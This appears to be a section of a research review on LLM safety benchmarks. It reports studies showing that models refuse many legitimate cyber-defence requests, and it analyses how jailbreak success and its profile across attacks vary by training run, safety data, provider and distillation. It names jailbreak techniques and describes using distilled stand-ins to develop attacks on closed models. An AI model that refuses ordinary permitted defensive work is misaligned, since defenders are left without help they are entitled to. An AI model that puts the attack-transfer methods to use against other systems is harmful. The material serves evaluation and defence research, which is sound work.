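Over-refusal is the equivalent problem for cyber requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the study of students defending live systems in a competition, found that models refused 12.2% of legitimate requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

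Models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of those that didn't. The first group might have contained more alarming tasks, so the researchers rewrote those requests without the claim, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Giving the claim little weight is sensible, because attackers also pretend to be security researchers and a model can't check, but refusing more often because of it is harder to justify.

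The same study suggests that models refuse requests because their overall meaning resembles an attack, more than because they contain single alarming words. A statistical model that used only such words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance (0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while one that used a numerical summary of the prompt's whole meaning scored 0.827. Defenders' requests unavoidably resemble attacks in their overall meaning too.

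Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, show that the opposite mistake also occurs. They wrote two requests to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download the files and clear the logs. Three leading models refused the one with a malicious introduction and carried out the other, although the actions were identical. Linder and colleagues want models to judge the technical substance of a request, including how much it would help an attacker and how often defenders need it, and to ignore the stated purpose. By that standard, a benchmark whose requests all announce a malicious purpose measures only shallow refusal. This may be why GLM-5.2 did so well on one such benchmark and refused nothing in the exploit tasks.

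The three models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* also took part in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, although the version of Claude may not have been the same:

| Model | Legitimate defence requests refused | Attacks that succeeded in the 2025 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% | 1.85% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 2.41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% | 6.49% |

The model that refused defenders most often was also the hardest to attack. Three models are too few to rule out chance, and all three date from 2024. But we would expect this order if general caution raised both refusal and attack resistance, which is another reason to measure over-refusal alongside them.

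Visible refusals matter less in David and Gervais's (2026) study of agents, *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. They compared four standard models with versions that other developers had altered to refuse less. Across 1,500 runs in a closed environment, the agents worked on 30 authorised tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or checking that a patch worked.

| Model | Tasks completed, standard version | Tasks completed, less restricted version |
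|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Neither version of the 31B Gemma model ever refused, although the results look as if safety training greatly reduced performance. The standard version was worse than the altered one at naming the specific code responsible for a flaw, and also at ordinary programming tasks unrelated to security. The altered Llama model mostly failed to use its tools properly. The alterations had evidently changed more than refusal, so the experiment cannot isolate how refusal affects performance. It does show that a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how useful or careful it will be as a security agent.

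### Do these cases refute a general trait?

The benchmark results refute a strong version of the claim that robustness is a general trait, in which one property determines how a model responds to every malicious instruction. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests in chat but none of the exploit tasks, and GPT-5 ignored nearly all injections in one test but followed half of them in another.

Such exceptions do not refute the weaker claim that the scores tend to rise and fall together, which allows for many of them. If refusal and injection scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of *r*, the probability that two models drawn at random rank in opposite orders on the two tests is arccos(*r*) / π. With a correlation of 0.6, a buyer who used refusal scores to pick the more injection-resistant of two models would choose wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin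 toss.

Researchers could show that refusal and injection resistance are separate by finding one change to a model that moves only its injection score and another that moves only its refusal score, a pattern psychologists call a double dissociation. *Meta-SecAlign* raised injection resistance, but without a refusal benchmark, it is unclear whether refusal stayed the same. David and Gervais had models altered to refuse less but did not test them for injection. Running the missing benchmark on each set of models would be a far more direct test than another comparison between families, provided researchers also checked for damage to the models' general abilities.

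## Whether robustness belongs to the family or to the single training run

Comparing families makes sense only if robustness carries over from a family's earlier models to its new ones. Whether it does depends on what one measures. A model's level, which benchmarks report, is the average success rate of attacks against it. Its profile is which attack prompts work and which fail. A developer who wants to know whether last year's jailbreaks will work on this year's model needs to know the profile as well.

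Suppose testers send four jailbreaks to three models, many times each, and record how often the models comply:

| Jailbreak | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 90% | 10% | 45% |
| Base64 text | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Academic framing | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Faked system message | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Level (average) | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Models A and B comply equally often overall, but their profiles across attacks are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. Role-play, which works on A, fails nine times in ten on B. Model C complies half as often as A, but their profiles correlate at +1 because the same attacks work best on both.

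### Training the same model twice

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether a second training run on the same data would produce a model with the same weaknesses. They started from DataDecide, an open collection of models that differ in their pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. DataDecide has 25 data recipes, each a choice of source texts and filters, and three pretraining runs per recipe. The runs for each recipe differ only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data.

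The resulting 75 base models have one billion parameters each. Chang and colleagues gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 2,000 from WildJailbreak and 1,212 from HarmBench, and sampled 20 responses to each prompt. A judge model marked whether each response was a refusal. A model's profile is a list of 3,212 rates, one per prompt, and the correlation between two profiles shows how consistently the same prompts jailbreak both models.

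Two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data. Using a different run therefore lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

Even an exact repeat of a training run does not reproduce its profile. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with the same seed, starting weights and data order. Models from these repeats correlated with the original's, and with each other's, at 0.844 on average, barely higher than models from different seeds did. The weights began to diverge at the first training step, probably because graphics chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences grew.

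Much of the 0.811 correlation comes from differences between prompts that affect every model. Some requests are easy for any model to recognise as harmful, and some jailbreak templates work on nearly every model. The HarmBench prompts combine 300 requests with 91 templates, so Chang and colleagues could estimate the average effect of each request and each template and subtract both. This left the effects of particular request-template combinations, on which models from the same run correlated at 0.946, models from different runs on the same data at 0.421, and models with different data at 0.365.

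The differences between runs are large enough to mislead an attacker or a tester. Of the 91 templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues also used a model's profile on 50 randomly chosen prompts to identify which of the 75 runs it came from, and were right 98% of the time.

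Chang and colleagues traced about half of the difference between runs to how strongly each prompt activates the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. They measured this strength on every prompt in one model, then adjusted a model from another run to match, prompt by prompt. Across twelve pairs of models, this closed 49% of the gap between the correlation for different runs and the correlation for the same run. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two models' profiles became less similar.

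### Correcting for noisy scores

These correlations would have been lower without a correction for sampling noise. If a model's true rate of compliance with a prompt is 50%, a rate measured from 20 responses has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. So even two identical models would get somewhat different scores, and the measured correlation between them would be below 1.

The remedy is another of Charles Spearman's inventions. It divides the measured correlation by the reliability of the two sets of scores:

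r_corrected = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b).

A model's reliability, ρ, is the correlation one would expect between its profile and a second profile measured in the same way. To estimate it, Chang and colleagues split each model's 20 responses into odd- and even-numbered halves and correlated the two resulting profiles. Ten responses are noisier than twenty, so they adjusted that correlation, *h*, upwards:

ρ = 2h / (1 + h).

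If two halves of a test correlate at 0.90, the full test has a reliability of about 0.95. In a first batch of twelve models, the reliabilities were close to 0.945. Correcting for this raised the correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 for models from the same run and from 0.767 to 0.811 for models from different runs.

Chang and colleagues also used the twelve models to check their method. They repeated each model's safety training with the same seed, changing only how they spread the work across chips, so the repeats should have behaved like the originals. After correction, the correlation between the two sets rose from 0.945 to 1.00, as expected.

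The same problem affects any comparison of refusal and injection scores. If two short benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 between the abilities they measure will show up as only 0.48. A weak correlation may therefore mean the tests were too short, rather than that the abilities are separate.

The correction removes random noise but not a judge's consistent mistakes. The judge model marked about 55% of an audited sample as compliance, while two of the paper's authors, labelling by hand, marked about 30%. Models from the same run write very similar responses, so a repeated mistake could make them look more alike than they are. To test for this, the two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models. On their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.635 for models from the same run and 0.479 for models from different runs. The difference of 0.156 has a 95%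 interval of 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect also appears in human labels, though its size is uncertain.

### What determines the level

Pretraining data affected the level of robustness more than its profile. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are imprecise. The interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a second judge model, that share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's share rose to 49%.

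The differences behind these percentages were also small. Judging by the standard deviations that Chang and colleagues report, two models from separate runs of one recipe would typically differ by about five percentage points, which is enough to change a close ranking. When they compared one model from each of two recipes, the order contradicted the recipes' six-model averages 23% of the time. But chance variation of this size between runs could not produce the gap that CAISI found between DeepSeek and American models on jailbreaks.

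The shares also provide a partial check on the within-family correlation of 0.8 used in the estimates of effective sample size. Among these models, the corresponding correlation for the level is 0.81 (49% plus 32%) when two models share a pretraining run and 0.49 when they share only the data. Commercial families differ from each other in far more than pretraining data, so the correlation within them may be higher than 0.49.

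### Changing the safety data

All of those models learned to refuse from the same examples. Chang and colleagues also took the three base models of their main recipe and replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of safety training with the same number from other public collections. The share of jailbreaks that the judge counted as successful fell from 49% to 25%, although they had expected the models to become more vulnerable. On two related recipes it fell by 16 and 14 points. Changing the safety examples therefore changed the success rate much more than a new pretraining run did, which directly supports the view that safety training causes differences in robustness to jailbreaks.

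The new examples also changed which jailbreaks worked:

| Two models with the same pretraining data | All prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same run, same safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Different runs, same safety data | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same run, different safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different runs, different safety data | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

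Across all the prompts, changing the safety data altered the profile more than changing the training run did. The profile is specific to a single run only when the safety training stays the same, and Chang and colleagues limit their claim to that case.

However, almost all of the effect came from WildJailbreak. The original safety data contained nearly 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set, and removing them probably changed how the models responded to similar test prompts. On the HarmBench jailbreaks, models from the same run still agreed at 0.821 after the safety data changed, slightly more than models from different runs with identical safety data (0.773). The safety examples therefore seem to have determined how models responded to attacks that resembled them, while the pretraining run seems to have had more influence on responses to other attacks.

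It is hard to say how far this applies to commercial models. A model with a billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and the experiment used one main recipe for safety training, without the rounds of attack and repair that large companies carry out. The gap between runs was about as large or slightly larger in models of 150 and 300 million parameters, which doesn't suggest that it disappears with size. But nobody has repeated the comparison at the size of a commercial model, and pretraining several models that large would be very expensive. The experiment also didn't test prompt injection, so it is unknown whether planted instructions would show the same split between level and profile.

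### How well a provider's average predicts a new model

DataDecide's models are far more alike than the models a customer chooses between. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Helm, Liu and Yang wanted to predict how often jailbreaks would succeed against a new model without running a full 2,622-prompt evaluation.

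Their method places models on a map according to how they answer. A separate program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For *m* prompts, the distance between models *i* and *j* is

D_ij = √(Σ_q ‖μ_iq − μ_jq‖² / m),

where μ_iq is the average embedding of model *i*'s answers to prompt *q*. Models that give similar answers end up close together. To predict a new model's level, the method uses the known levels of the models near it.

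Helm and colleagues repeatedly split 79 of the models into 50 with known levels and 29 to predict. One simple prediction for a new model was the average level of its provider's other models. This was harder to beat than the average of all 50 models, so knowing the provider helped somewhat. But combining the map with the new model's own results gave better predictions with five test prompts, and with just one when responses were judged by searching for refusal phrases.

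With five prompts and that judge, the best combination of methods was off by 10.8 percentage points on average. The provider's average must have been off by more, which is a large error for anyone choosing between two reasonably safe models. The comparison is a little unfair to provider averages, though, because many providers had only one model in the collection, and the prediction for those models used the average of all models instead. A provider is also a looser grouping than a family, since Google's models include both Gemini and Gemma.

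Five prompts are enough only because the tester already has answers from dozens of other models. On their own, five yes-or-no results have a standard error of up to 22 percentage points. The method therefore gave a new model's own results a weight of 17% with one prompt and 84% with 50.

Harmless prompts predicted susceptibility about as well as the typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues think this is because the map captures a model's general behavior rather than its weakness on a particular subject. That is plausible, because the map uses the whole text of each answer, not just whether the model refused. Models trained on similar examples will tend to answer ordinary questions alike, and they have probably had similar safety training too. But the harmless prompts came from a collection of attempted jailbreaks, so they may reveal more about refusal than everyday questions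 would.

Of all the categories, prompts about cybercrime and intrusion were the worst at predicting success rates in the others. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use a cyber refusal benchmark as a stand-in for wider safety. However, the study included no planted instructions, so it did not test whether cyber prompts predict injection resistance.

The developer's system prompt can matter more than the provider or the family. Helm and colleagues also ran one model, Google's small Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts of the kinds businesses use. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

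### Borrowing defences from similar models

The map also helped in choosing defences. Each defence was an example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, Helm and colleagues tried 220 examples and kept the one that blocked the most attacks. They then gave the chosen examples to other models.

For the 30 target models that shared a provider with one of the 23, a defence from the nearest model on the map reduced the attack success rate by 32.7 points on average. A defence from a model by the same provider reduced it by 28.6 points, no better than one from a model picked at random. The 4.1-point advantage was statistically significant, but it shrank to 0.9 points when a language model, rather than a search for refusal phrases, judged the answers.

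Behavioural neighbours did better because models from the same provider can behave quite differently from each other. When Helm and colleagues grouped the models by distance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell into a group with one model from Inflection and one from Z.ai, but no other Claude model. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini were grouped with reasoning models from Qwen and NVIDIA. The groups mixed models from different companies, though they were not sharply separated and most of the 82 models belonged to a single large group.

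Filters may account for some of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other Claude models. Helm and colleagues accessed every model through an online service and counted blocked requests as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied with an attack, and most of its responses were blocks with no explanation. A customer of that service would have had the same protection, but it may be weak evidence about the safety training that a later Claude model inherits.

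The defence examples mostly made models stricter without helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This was equally true of defences from neighbours and from the same provider. On 100 harmless prompts, the share that models answered fell from 73% to 41%, or from 68% to 47% with the language-model judge. Harmful answers on new attacks fell by roughly the same amount.

### Similar representations and distilled models

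The similarity of two models can be measured by their behaviour or by their internal workings. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested every model on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 techniques to the 313 StrongREJECT requests.

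To measure how similar two models are, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its representation of each one, the numbers it computes partway through processing the text. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose representations in that model were closest, called its neighbours. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbours their lists share, divided by the number that appear in either list. If two models shared 60 of 100 neighbours on every prompt, the score would be 60 / 140, or 0.43.

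Jailbreaks that were strong on one model usually worked on models with similar representations. No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so different representations don't guarantee protection. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues then tried to make models more similar through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). They did this across families, for example from a Gemma 2 teacher to a Qwen2.5 student. They used only the teacher's answers to harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safety training, they also trained it on refusals it had generated itself.

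Distillation raised the similarity between the Gemma and Qwen models from 0.28 to 0.42, and raised it by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three cases, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. An attacker could therefore train a stand-in on a closed model's ordinary answers and use it to develop jailbreaks for the closed model. Distilling one Llama model into another hardly changed their similarity, probably because models in a family already share training data or learned from one another.

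The refusals in the training data leave some doubt about why the attacks transferred. If the refusals made the student harder to break, the attacks that still worked on it would be stronger, and stronger attacks transfer better anyway. Training a student on the refusals alone would help separate the two explanations. The experiment measured transfer from student to teacher, so it tested less directly whether a student picks up weaknesses from its teacher, though this is likely.

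If a distilled model inherits weaknesses from both its base model and its teacher, it belongs to two families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the models in Helm and colleagues' collection, is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1. A tester who classified it under only one family might overlook jailbreaks that work on the other, so its training history is more informative than either family name.

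### What a family name predicts about a new member

A family name gives a rough idea of a new model's robustness if the developer has kept its safety training much the same. Large differences between families, such as those in the Arena, are unlikely to come from chance variation between training runs. But a developer can change the safety data without changing the name, and in Chang and colleagues' experiment new safety data halved the success rate of jailbreaks. Each new model therefore needs its own refusal test, even if the previous model in the family did well. A few dozen prompts may be enough to estimate its robustness, particularly if the tester can compare its answers with other models' answers.

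A model's family name is much less useful for predicting which attacks will work. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a second model trained on the same data in a separate run. The prompts succeeded about 7% less often, although the second model's training was no better. A company that tests its new model only on the jailbreaks that worked on the old one could mistake such a drop for progress. It needs to search for new attacks after a new pretraining run, a change of safety data or distillation from another family. It also needs to repeat its tests when it changes the system prompt.

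Each model's injection resistance also needs its own test. All three studies used attacks in which the user is the adversary, so they don't measure how well one family member's resistance to planted instructions predicts another's. The three Claude 4.5 models had similar scores in the Arena, but GPT-5 was much easier to hijack than GPT-5-Nano in *INFUSE*. A company that replaces the model behind its email agent with a newer one from the same family should rerun the injection test before giving the agent access to the mailbox.
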